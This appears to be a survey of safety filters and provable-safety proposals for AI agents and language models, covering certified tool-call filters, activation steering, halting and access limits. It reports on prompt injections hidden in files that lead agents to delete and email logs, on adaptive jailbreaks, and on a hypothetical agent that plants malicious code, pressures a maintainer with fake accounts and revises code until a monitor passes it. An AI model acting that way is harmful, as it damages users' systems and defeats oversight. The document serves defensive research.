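| Learned filter that uses the three true numbers | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

In the remaining runs the car did neither. The first two rows suggest that working from text instead of the true state lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. The comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-4o is less informative, because ReGuard had trained in this simulator for 66 hours and the GPT models had not trained in it.

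ReGuard tends to overestimate its ability to recover. It approved 99% of the commands from which its recovery would succeed, but also 44% of those from which it would fail. A braking envelope with that error rate could not guarantee safety, and Pandya and colleagues offer no guarantee for ReGuard. They also say that stakeholders would have to specify the failure set for any real use.

In the shopping test, an agent could remove at most five items from a cart and had to bring the total under $50 before checkout. Suppose the cart holds eight items costing $40, $30, $25, $20, $20, $15, $10 and $10. Removing the five most expensive leaves $35. But if the agent starts by removing the two $10 items, it has three removals left and cannot bring the total below $55, so failure is unavoidable even before checkout.

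ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, and its base model succeeded with five. A difference of two carts is weak evidence that the training helped. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any training for the task. A short program could compute the exact safe set for this problem by sorting the prices, so the example is mainly useful for showing that a margin can be measured in dollars as easily as in metres.

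The last test gave ReGuard only indirect control. It wrote advice to a driver, played by another language model, and intervened only when it rated the driver's intended move as dangerous:

| Simulated driver | Reached the goal alone | Reached it with advice | Failed alone | Failed with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% |
| Follows advice only if it sounds urgent | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% |

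With the second driver, ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put the recommended action in capital letters. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured how well it could persuade a driver, not whether it could choose the right advice. When it advised at every step, it improved on its untrained base model by only 2.5 percentage points with the first driver and 10.4 with the second. Real drivers may also respond quite differently from a language model.

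### A certificate for agents that use tools

Many agents act through tool calls, which are commands to do things like read a file or send an email. Baheri and Wei wanted a safety limit that would still hold after a company replaced an agent's language model. They achieved this with a proof that, as in a Simplex system, does not depend on the main controller, which here is the language model.

An agent's transcript can grow without limit, so the method reduces it to a few yes-or-no facts, called predicates. The file-system test uses four: whether the agent is in a protected directory, has permission to write, has received confirmation, and has issued a destructive call. These give 16 possible combinations, or states, and the agent can make six different calls. Each of the 96 pairs of state and call has its own probabilities for the next state, which makes the system a **controlled Markov chain**.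 The filter lists the calls the agent may make in each state.

The proof rests on four main assumptions:

1. The current facts and the chosen call determine the probabilities of the next state, and nothing else in the transcript affects them.
2. Harm is permanent, so an agent that enters an unsafe state never leaves it.
3. A special call, HALT, ends the task safely from any state that is not already unsafe.
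4. The probabilities do not depend on which model made the call.

Engineers must also list every state each call could lead to. Omitting a state breaks the guarantee, though including extra ones only makes the result more cautious.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs of past tasks and surround each estimate with a **confidence set** of plausible alternatives. If a call has *k* possible outcomes and the estimate uses *n* examples, the set contains all probabilities within a distance *β* of the estimate:

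*β* = √[(2/*n*) ln((2ᵏ − 2)*R*/*δ*)]

*R* is the number of pairs with uncertain outcomes, and *δ* is the accepted chance that at least one of the sets does not contain the true probabilities. The distance sums the differences across all outcomes, so at most *β*/2 of the probability can shift from one outcome to another. They fix *n* before looking at the logs because an agent's earlier results influence its later calls, so choosing *n* afterwards could bias the estimate.

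For a call with two outcomes and 4,000 examples, with *R* = 96 and *δ* = 5%, *β*/2 is about 3.2%. If the call caused harm in 1% of the examples, the calculation allows for a true rate of up to 4.2%. If the logs contain fewer examples than the planned number, the calculation allows for any rate up to 100%.

The next step is to calculate the worst probability of harm within *k* more calls:

*V*ₖ(*s*) = max over permitted *a* of max over plausible *q* of Σ *q*(*s*′) *V*ₖ₋₁(*s*′)

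Here *a* is a call, *q* is a set of probabilities from the confidence set, and the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. With no calls left, the value is one in unsafe states and zero elsewhere, and it is always zero after HALT. A computer starts from these values and works backwards. If an agent can repeat a call that carries a plausible 4.2% risk each time, the worst-case risk over ten calls is 1 − 0.958¹⁰, or about 35%. The filter would have to forbid that call to meet a 5% limit.

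The calculation assumes that the language model always makes the most harmful choice the filter permits, whereas the controller in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does its best to avoid failure. The theorem therefore guarantees, with confidence 1 − *δ*, that no model that makes only permitted calls can exceed the calculated risk. On a small grid where Baheri and Wei knew the true probabilities, one filter had a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. The certificates also held in all 100 sets of logs at each of two sizes.

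### The file-system test

The agent's task was to change a live system after getting confirmation. It could do harm by giving itself write access to the system before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did either.

An ordinary statistical model of these logs assigned zero probability to harms that did not appear in them. A filter built on that model certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and an adversary then caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter instead assumes that an untested call could lead to any outcome on its list. It forbade about four of the 96 pairs, and the adversary could not cause any harm.

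They then placed seven controllers behind the filter: the scripted agent and six versions of Qwen2.5, an older family of language models. Each controller ran 150 tasks. In 39 of these, a file contained hidden instructions to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, between 0% and 84.7% of each controller's tasks ended in an unsafe state. With it, none of the 1,050 tasks did, so the average rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

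The largest model followed the hidden instructions to an unsafe outcome in 31 of the 39 attacks. The filter blocked the deletions, and the model still completed 55.3% of its tasks, the same share as without the filter. A mid-sized model's completion rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because the filter blocked its premature request for write access and prompted it to try again, and the model then often went back to get confirmation.

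These results are good evidence that the filter keeps agents out of the unsafe states on its list, but not that the list covers everything a user would consider harmful. The models replied only with the name of a tool, and none of the four facts records what the agent writes, so a confirmed change that ruined the live system would have counted as a success.

Another advantage of the four facts is that software can check them exactly. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) contrasts such conditions with those that only a fallible judge can evaluate, such as whether a message contains personal information. If a predicate depends on such a judge, the certificate is valid only when the judge is right.

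### What happens when a fact is missing

The first assumption fails if the list of facts leaves out something important. Baheri and Wei test for this by checking whether the previous state helps predict the next one when the current state and call are known. If it does, the current state is missing something.

With all four facts, the test found no problem in any of the 15 state–call pairs with enough data. Deleting the fact about confirmation led the test to find a problem in four of seven pairs. Without that fact, the same call in what looked like the same state had different consequences, depending on whether the agent had received confirmation earlier.

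Passing the test proves little, because the test can only examine pairs that appear in the logs and can miss dependence on events further back. Baheri and Wei also show how to allow for a small violation. If the probabilities can vary with the hidden history by a distance of up to *η*, the risk limit for a task of *T* calls rises by up to *Tη*/2. For ten calls, an *η* of 0.01 could add five percentage points, which equals the whole 5% risk budget in the file-system test. The allowance is therefore useful only if the facts capture nearly everything that matters.

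*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also turns yes-or-no facts into a Markov chain, with domain experts defining the unsafe states. It learns how a particular agent tends to behave and intervenes when the predicted probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. This can give early warning, but the predictions may not apply to a new model, which may behave differently. In the driving tests, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each chain from 30 recorded runs, which they acknowledge is far too few for a formal guarantee.

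### Activations as the state

A program can directly read the price of a shopping cart or the permissions on a file system, but it has no direct measure of how harmful a paragraph is. Methods that filter text therefore use a trained classifier as the failure margin.

Karnik and Bansal represent a partly written response by the activations for its latest token at one layer of the language model. Their failure margin is 0.5 minus the probability that the response is offensive, as estimated by a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. A second network predicts the lowest margin the response will reach. If the prediction is too low, the method tries small random changes to the activations and keeps the one with the best predicted result.

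They call the states with a predicted failure a backward reachable tube, but the prediction assumes that nobody intervenes. Steering may still prevent the model from producing offensive text from such a state.

For Llama 2 7B, the monitor flagged 98% of offensive responses and 25% of inoffensive ones. On prompts that normally led to offensive text, steering made 54% to 85% of responses inoffensive, depending on the model. The classifier that defined failure also scored the results, so these figures measure how well the method satisfies that classifier. One steered response included a question about how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm", which the classifier correctly scored as inoffensive even though it is nonsense.

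BarrierSteer is closer to the control barrier functions used for vehicles. Tran and colleagues train a function *b* to be positive for the activations of safe responses and negative for those of harmful ones. They label whole responses, so every token in a harmful response counts as unsafe, even those in harmless opening sentences. While the model writes, BarrierSteer makes the smallest change to the model's activations that satisfies the same barrier condition as a car's safety filter. A constant *α* sets the strength of the correction.

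BarrierSteer combines functions for different kinds of harm into one that is positive only if all of them are. Tran and colleagues prove that, under local assumptions, activations inside the learned safe set stay there and activations outside move back towards it. They assume the activations can change by any amount between tokens, much like the robots in Kim's criticism that can set their velocity directly.

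They measured how often attackers could make the models produce harmful text:

| Model | Standard attacks, undefended | With BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, undefended | With BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

The standard attacks used new harmful requests but the same nine methods that had supplied BarrierSteer's training data. The adaptive attack, which was not used in training, searches for prompts that work against the defended model. Defences usually perform best against attacks they were trained on, so the last column better indicates how BarrierSteer would handle a determined attacker. That column still shows a large improvement for three of the four models.

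Stronger corrections help against the adaptive attack but make the model less useful. On Qwen2, raising *α* from 0.01 to 1 reduced the attack's success rate from 25% to 3%. But the model then refused 77% of harmless requests, up from 29%, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%.

### Why the proof is only as good as the classifier

BarrierSteer's theorem concerns the sign of *b*. It does not prove that activations with a positive *b* produce harmless text, and Tran and colleagues say their guarantee depends on the learned function capturing the intended safety property.

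If a classifier misses 2% of harmful responses, a filter that enforces its boundary perfectly will still let all of those through, and an attacker who looks for the misses could succeed far more than 2% of the time. Some harmful text still got past BarrierSteer in the adaptive attack, but the success rate alone is not enough to tell whether the classifier missed the harm or the correction failed to move the activations far enough.

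A car's envelope has the same weakness if someone enters the wrong position for a wall, but an engineer can check that position with a tape measure. Checking a harm classifier requires further human judgements, or another classifier trained on them.

Vehicle engineers add a buffer to allow for small errors, and *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does the same for text. Its filter keeps a toxicity score a fixed margin below its limit. The mathematics requires a smooth classifier, so the method allows a smooth substitute for the original. If the substitute's score never differs from the original's by more than 0.04 and the filter keeps a margin of 0.10, the original score stays at least 0.06 below the limit.

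This works because the difference between two scores can be bounded. Nobody has a comparable bound on the difference between a toxicity score and the harm a reader suffers, so nobody can tell how large that buffer should be. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to an idealised language model and its score, not to a deployed system. Their model also places no limit on the size of the correction, which is like designing a car's envelope as if its brakes had unlimited force.

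### When halting is not safe

Baheri and Wei's proof relies heavily on the assumption that HALT is safe. A filter that permits only HALT has a certified risk of zero, so at least one filter always meets the limit. Karnik and Bansal also suggest halting, or passing the case to a human, as a simple fallback.

Pandya and colleagues argue that refusing to act can cause an accident, as when an agent stops steering a car that is heading for an obstacle. They tested a monitor modelled on Llama Guard, a guardrail that blocks unsafe text but offers no alternative. The monitor did not help more cars reach the goal, and it had the lowest failure rate in their comparison only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened.

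Their simulated car has no brakes, which makes halting impossible by design. A real car can often stop safely. The general point still holds, and the equations of control explain why. For many systems the rate of change of the state is:

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*

Halting sets the control *u* to zero, but *f*(*x*), the part of the motion that needs no control, continues. In a file system that nobody else is using, *f* is zero, so nothing changes after the agent stops. A car at speed keeps moving under *f* and hits the obstacle. The shopping agent's cart is over budget and checkout is approaching, so doing nothing guarantees failure.

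Whether halting is safe can also change during a task. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues describe a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Halting is harmless before the agent lights the stove, but if it halts later, while fetching a parcel from the porch, the stove stays on unattended.

In the household tests, the strictest halting rule reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.6%. Warning the agent and letting it choose again reduced it by only 65.4%, but kept 80.4% of the original task completion, more than halting did. Halting is attractive when an unfinished task does little harm and nothing dangerous is already under way.

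Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere, and that even pressing an escalator's stop button can injure riders. The EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state", but Perez finds that such rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility to include reversing an agent's actions as well as stopping it. It makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary, which is possible only if the actions are reversible. *POLAR* (2026) describes a gate that blocks a tool call unless a list that people write in advance includes an acceptable way to reverse it. In tests with airline bookings, the gate improved the average score of four out of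 six agents. The list also has to account for effects outside the software, since cancelling a booking may not return the full fare.

Baheri and Wei's method could drop the safe-stop assumption by treating HALT as an ordinary call with its own possible outcomes. The same backward calculation would still work, but some states might then have no call that meets the risk limit. The filter would have to keep the agent from entering those states, as a braking envelope does for a car.

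## Can AI harms be defined as a set of states?

Filters for AI agents work best when software can read the failure directly, as it can with an overspent budget or a deleted file. Some researchers want to extend the method to the most serious harms that AI could cause. Others argue that nobody can specify harm completely. The two sides disagree about four claims:

- People can state a harm precisely enough for a computer to check.
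- A model can predict whether an AI's action will lead to that harm.
- A computer can prove that the permitted actions avoid it.
- Developers and governments will agree to enforce the result.

### Three proposals for provable limits

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest proposal, which is to build hardware that requires a proof of safety before it acts. A data-centre chip would run only programs that carry such a proof, and a DNA synthesis machine would reject any order without one. They point out that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. AI could write the programs and the proofs, but not the program that checks them. An untrusted AI can do this work because checking a proof is much easier than finding it. One checker they cite has only about 300 lines of code.

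Tegmark and Omohundro argue that mathematically proving safety is the only path to controllable AI. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events must violate it, and a capable adversary may find that sequence. The argument is sound for a machine that the mathematics describes completely, but it does not cover anything the description omits, such as physical tampering with a chip. They list tamper detection among the problems still to solve.

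*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts. A world model describes how an AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the model. For the car and the wall, the world model is the equations of motion, the specification is the rule that the distance must not fall below zero, and the verifier provides the proof that braking in time satisfies the rule.

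They accept that a world model may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most *ε* at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is actually safe with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* = 0.1%, this lower bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. One remedy they suggest is to approve an AI for a limited time, after which it must pass a new check or switch to a safe mode.

Bajcsy and Fisac want to apply safety filters to conversations. They treat a person's critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, as limits the AI must never violate, and the person's preferences as goals to pursue within those limits. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl is harmless at that moment, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. The filter should therefore change the advice to specify a microwave-safe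 bowl.

Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem resembles the guarantee for a Simplex system. If the conversation starts in a safe state, the monitor correctly predicts whether a fallback would keep it safe, and the person behaves within assumed limits, then the AI's internal state never enters the set that the AI classifies as failure. This guarantee concerns the AI's representation of the person, so an AI that has no information about a user's nut allergy can recommend a dangerous meal without contradicting the theorem. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest several ways to learn such needs, including rules set by society, direct feedback and observation of the user. They expect only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

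### What had become of the proposals by late 2026

Dalrymple led a programme based on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its output.

In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, the new programme director, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that £18 million moved from that plan to tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become "less likely". The programme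 now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in 2027.

The claim about finding proofs has held up better than the claim about agreement. This is a particular problem for Tegmark and Omohundro, because their plan needs a global hardware standard. Bajcsy and Fisac's proposal needs less political agreement, because one company can install a filter on its own product. ReGuard comes closest to the filter they described, but its tests used simulated tasks and it offers no guarantee.

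### Proofs about models and facts about the world

Critics of provable safety object that a proof applies to a model, and that nobody can model the most worrying threats well enough. Their standard example is DNA synthesis, where proving that an arbitrary sequence is harmless would require predicting what it could do inside a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells, nearly all of them more complicated.

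Defenders reply that engineers can choose to build systems that are easy to verify, and can try to prove narrower claims about them. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If those pathogens are on a list, the proof is about comparing sequences and does not require simulating a body. This answers the critics' objection for listed pathogens, but it does not show that the list is complete. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious system that would reject any sequence with harmful uses, and the objection still applies to that system.

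Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI able to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would need an accurate understanding of the world, so if such an AI is possible, a good enough world model should be possible too. But an attacker needs to find only one route to harm, so it could succeed with an understanding of the world too incomplete for a verifier, which has to rule out every route.

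People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things a person might do, then proving that the AI is safe for all of them. But a set broad enough to include every possible reaction may leave the AI with nothing it can safely say. Traffic engineers use the same approach for other drivers and face the same difficulty.

A regulator who receives a correct proof still needs some reason to believe that it describes the system actually in use. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems.

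### Does Young's theorem rule out "collision"?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification of harm can ever be complete. Let *O* be the true verdict on whether a situation is harmful, and let *I* be the information in the specification. Writing MI for mutual information and H for entropy, the theorem is:

MI(*O*; *I*) < H(*O*)

H(*O*) is the uncertainty about the verdict, in bits, before anyone consults the specification. MI(*O*; *I*) is the amount of that uncertainty the specification removes. So according to the theorem, some uncertainty always remains.

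Its main assumption is that *O* is external, meaning that something outside the specification determines what counts as harm. Young infers from this that *O* contains information that *I* lacks. A complete specification would contradict this, because it would determine *O* fully.

The inference from "external" to "contains information that *I* lacks" assumes the conclusion. A legislature sets the speed limit, but a car's software can copy the number exactly. In a later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), Young requires H(*O*) to be above zero and describes this as the case where a concept is ambiguous or depends on context. But entropy above zero does not imply ambiguity. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a camera can record the result perfectly. Young also cites the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing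 a signal cannot add information about its source. This limits the specification to at most H(*O*), but does not rule out that it contains exactly that much.

Read literally, the theorem would also rule out a complete specification of "collision", because events on the road determine whether two cars have touched. Young does not seem to want this result, and says that in structural engineering the gap between specification and reality is small and measurable. Vehicle engineers handle a similar gap by using a proxy for collision, such as zero distance between two outlines, and adding a buffer.

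A specification can be incomplete and still safe if all its errors are false alarms. Young proposes MI(*O*; *I*)/H(*O*) as a measure of how well aligned a system is, but this ratio does not distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 traffic situations lead to a collision, and compare two warning rules:

| Rule | Collisions missed | False alarms | Young's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
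| Wide buffer | 0 | 100 | 0.57 |
| Narrow buffer | 10 | 0 | 0.83 |

The narrow buffer is better aligned by Young's measure, although it misses a tenth of the collisions. An engineer designing a safety envelope would still choose the wide buffer.

Young's point about disagreement is stronger. If 80% of people count a hurtful but honest remark as harm and 20% do not, the uncertainty about the word's meaning is 0.72 bits, and more data about the remark will not reduce it. Someone with authority can choose a definition, as engineers do when they decide that a car resting against a wall has stopped safely. But people who disagree may then reject the system.

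A wide buffer also requires a quantity that gives warning of every instance of the harm. For car collisions, that quantity is distance, because two cars cannot collide unless the distance between them reaches zero. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for emotional harm, so a filter required to prevent every instance might have to block nearly all conversation.

### Safety as not causing harm

The definition of safety can also be narrower than "no harm occurs". In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, Manheim notes that people call a driver safe for driving defensively, even though another car could still hit them. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety gives cars a mathematical version of this standard. Manheim suggests enforcing it with a verified safety filter around the neural network that drives. The safety proof would depend on measured failure rates for the sensors and on assumptions about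 other road users.

This standard makes a guarantee possible, because no car can prevent every reckless driver from hitting it. But it is too weak for some AI harms. Manheim points out that an AI that explains how to make a bioweapon has only enabled someone else to do harm. He suggests a rule modelled on the criminal law against giving material help to an attack, and would accept many false alarms to enforce it. He thinks people would first have to develop new rules for an AI that acts outside human control, because laws written for humans would not fit.

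### Five harms compared

The ten conditions for giving a harm an envelope are easier to judge for particular harms than for "harm" in general:

| Harm | Candidate variables | Dynamics | Fallback | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overspending a budget | Money spent, money committed, rate of spending | Purchases and running charges | Decline payments and close services | The account holder |
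| Irreversible deletion | Number of usable copies, time left to restore them | Deletion, overwriting, expiry of backups | Block the deletion or restore the data | The data's owner and anyone with legal rights over it |
| Help with a pathogen | The sequence ordered or advice requested, the user's authorisation | Biology, and what the user does next | Refuse and refer the request to an expert | Governments, biosecurity experts, suppliers and researchers |
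| Manipulation of a user | The user's beliefs, wishes and dependence on the AI | How the user responds over many conversations | Disclose, stop persuading, involve another person | Users, psychologists and regulators |
| Slow loss of human control over institutions | Decisions that people can reverse, staff able to take over | Years of delegation, competition and lost skills | Return the work to people | The public, governments, employers and workers |

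**Overspending** meets nearly all the conditions, and the account holder can set the budget without consulting anyone else. But the limit has to take effect before the money runs out. Suppose an agent with a budget of $1,000 rents servers for $100 an hour and needs three hours to shut them down without losing work. It must start shutting them down once it has spent $700, because the shutdown will use the remaining $300, which is the agent's stopping distance. If charges arrive late or prices can change, the agent also needs a buffer.

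**Irreversible deletion** is also measurable, because software can count copies and test whether they work. Suppose a storage service keeps deleted files for 30 days and restoring them takes two days. If the agent does nothing after a deletion, the files are permanently lost, so it must start restoring them by day 28. A filter could avoid this deadline by requiring a second working copy before any deletion.

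The exceptions are harder to list. Overwriting a file or losing an encryption key can destroy data without a delete command. Privacy law sometimes requires a company to erase data permanently, so a rule to always keep a copy would sometimes be illegal to follow. An engineer can probably handle both problems in a well-understood file system, but an agent that uses many outside services may have no reliable count of the copies.

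**Help with a pathogen** presents two problems, one of which is screening synthesis orders. A synthesis company can compare each order with a list of controlled sequences and refuse any match. Refusal is a good fallback because nothing dangerous exists yet, and a false alarm usually only delays a legitimate researcher. Failure to stop a dangerous order is measurable and widely accepted as terrible, though experts still have to agree on which sequences to list and who may order them.

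Advice is much harder to bound. Whether an explanation contributes to an attack depends on the user's intentions, what the user already knows and later events that the AI cannot observe. The AI cannot take an explanation back. Developers can still use a filter to block whole topics, as Manheim's tolerance for false alarms would suggest. This gives a clearer boundary, but some students and doctors would lose useful information, and the filter would still need a classifier to recognise the topic.

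**Manipulation** fails most of the conditions. The important variables are inside the user's mind, and the AI can only infer them from words and behaviour. The same message can also be a warning in one situation and manipulation in another. ReGuard learned to write in capital letters to persuade a simulated driver to avoid an obstacle, which was reasonable because the obstacle was real. A salesperson could use the same technique to convince a customer of an emergency that doesn't exist.

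Asking users whether they feel manipulated is not enough, because a successfully manipulated user may approve. Bajcsy and Fisac warn that someone with an accurate model of how people respond could use it to exploit them. Ending the conversation is also an uncertain fallback, since it does not undo a false belief and may abandon someone in distress.

Developers could instead forbid specific practices, such as pretending to be human or hiding a sales commission. These rules are useful, but they are proxies. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once someone optimises for it. An AI trained to persuade people within such rules may find forms of manipulation that the rules do not mention.

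**Slow loss of human control** has no agreed point of failure. An institution can hand thousands of decisions to AI, each for a good reason, without anyone being able to say when people lost control. It can also lose the ability to work without AI before anyone notices. Suppose a benefits office has 40 caseworkers and would need 25 to process claims without AI. If a fifth of the staff leave each year and the office doesn't replace them, about 26 remain after two years and 20 after three. The office appears to run normally, but during the third year it loses the ability to switch the AI off safely.

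An office could set an envelope for this one danger by always keeping 25 trained caseworkers. That would cost money, and a rival that did not do it would be cheaper. The envelope would also leave larger questions open, such as whether the public can still contest the office's decisions. Ammann's concern is whether institutions can adopt the technology without losing the channels people use to keep those institutions aligned with their interests. No model predicts this over decades. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge a related limit to their own plan, that technical safety work will not be enough if an AI company captures its national government.

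### A permitted action with harmful content

Suppose an AI agent submits malicious code to a public software project, then creates fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

This case is difficult for a safety envelope because submitting code to such a project is normally helpful. An agent can use the same command, with the same permissions, on the same project, to repair a fault or to plant one. A filter that tracks only the command, permissions and project cannot distinguish the two, and tracking whether the code is malicious requires someone or something to judge the code.

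An agent's own model might classify an attack as harmful when asked and still carry it out, which is a good reason to have a separate monitor decide what is harmful. A monitor that was right only most of the time would still be easy to defeat if the agent could keep revising its code until the code passed.

Under Tegmark and Omohundro's approach, a software project would accept code only if the sender supplied a proof that the code met its specification. This could exclude many security faults, provided the maintainers had written down what the code must never do. It would not stop an agent from using fake accounts to pressure the maintainers.

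Blocking the agent's internet access would prevent both the malicious code and the pressure on the maintainer without requiring a definition of malice, but it would also block a useful repair.

### Limiting access instead of defining harm

Many of the proposals' most practical ideas work this way. Young wants hardware that limits a robot's speed, force and reach regardless of what its software does, much as a circuit breaker trips whatever the current is for. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips that work only in permitted places or for a limited time. ARIA's pivot led Dalrymple to consider a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

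There is good evidence that engineers can make such limits very reliable. Ammann reports that formally verified components, including seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. The main obstacle was the human work each proof required, which AI is likely to reduce.

Limiting an agent's access can restrict harms that nobody has thought of. If an agent can spend at most $100 and can change only a copy of the company's files, it cannot empty the bank account or destroy the originals, whatever its reasons for trying. The access limit is nearly the whole specification for preventing overspending and deletion. Controlling synthesis machines blocks one important route to harm from pathogens, even when nobody can judge the AI's advice.

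The protection is weaker when a small amount of access can have a large effect. A $100 spending limit does little to restrict what an agent buys, and an agent that can only write messages can still manipulate the person who reads them. Agents also need a limit as a group, because ten thousand agents with $100 each can spend a million dollars.

Access also makes an agent useful, so its owner has a reason to keep extending it. Suppose the benefits office lets its AI approve claims of up to $500, then raises the limit to $5,000 after a good year, and later removes it. Verified software could enforce each limit perfectly, but the office would still have to decide when to stop raising it.
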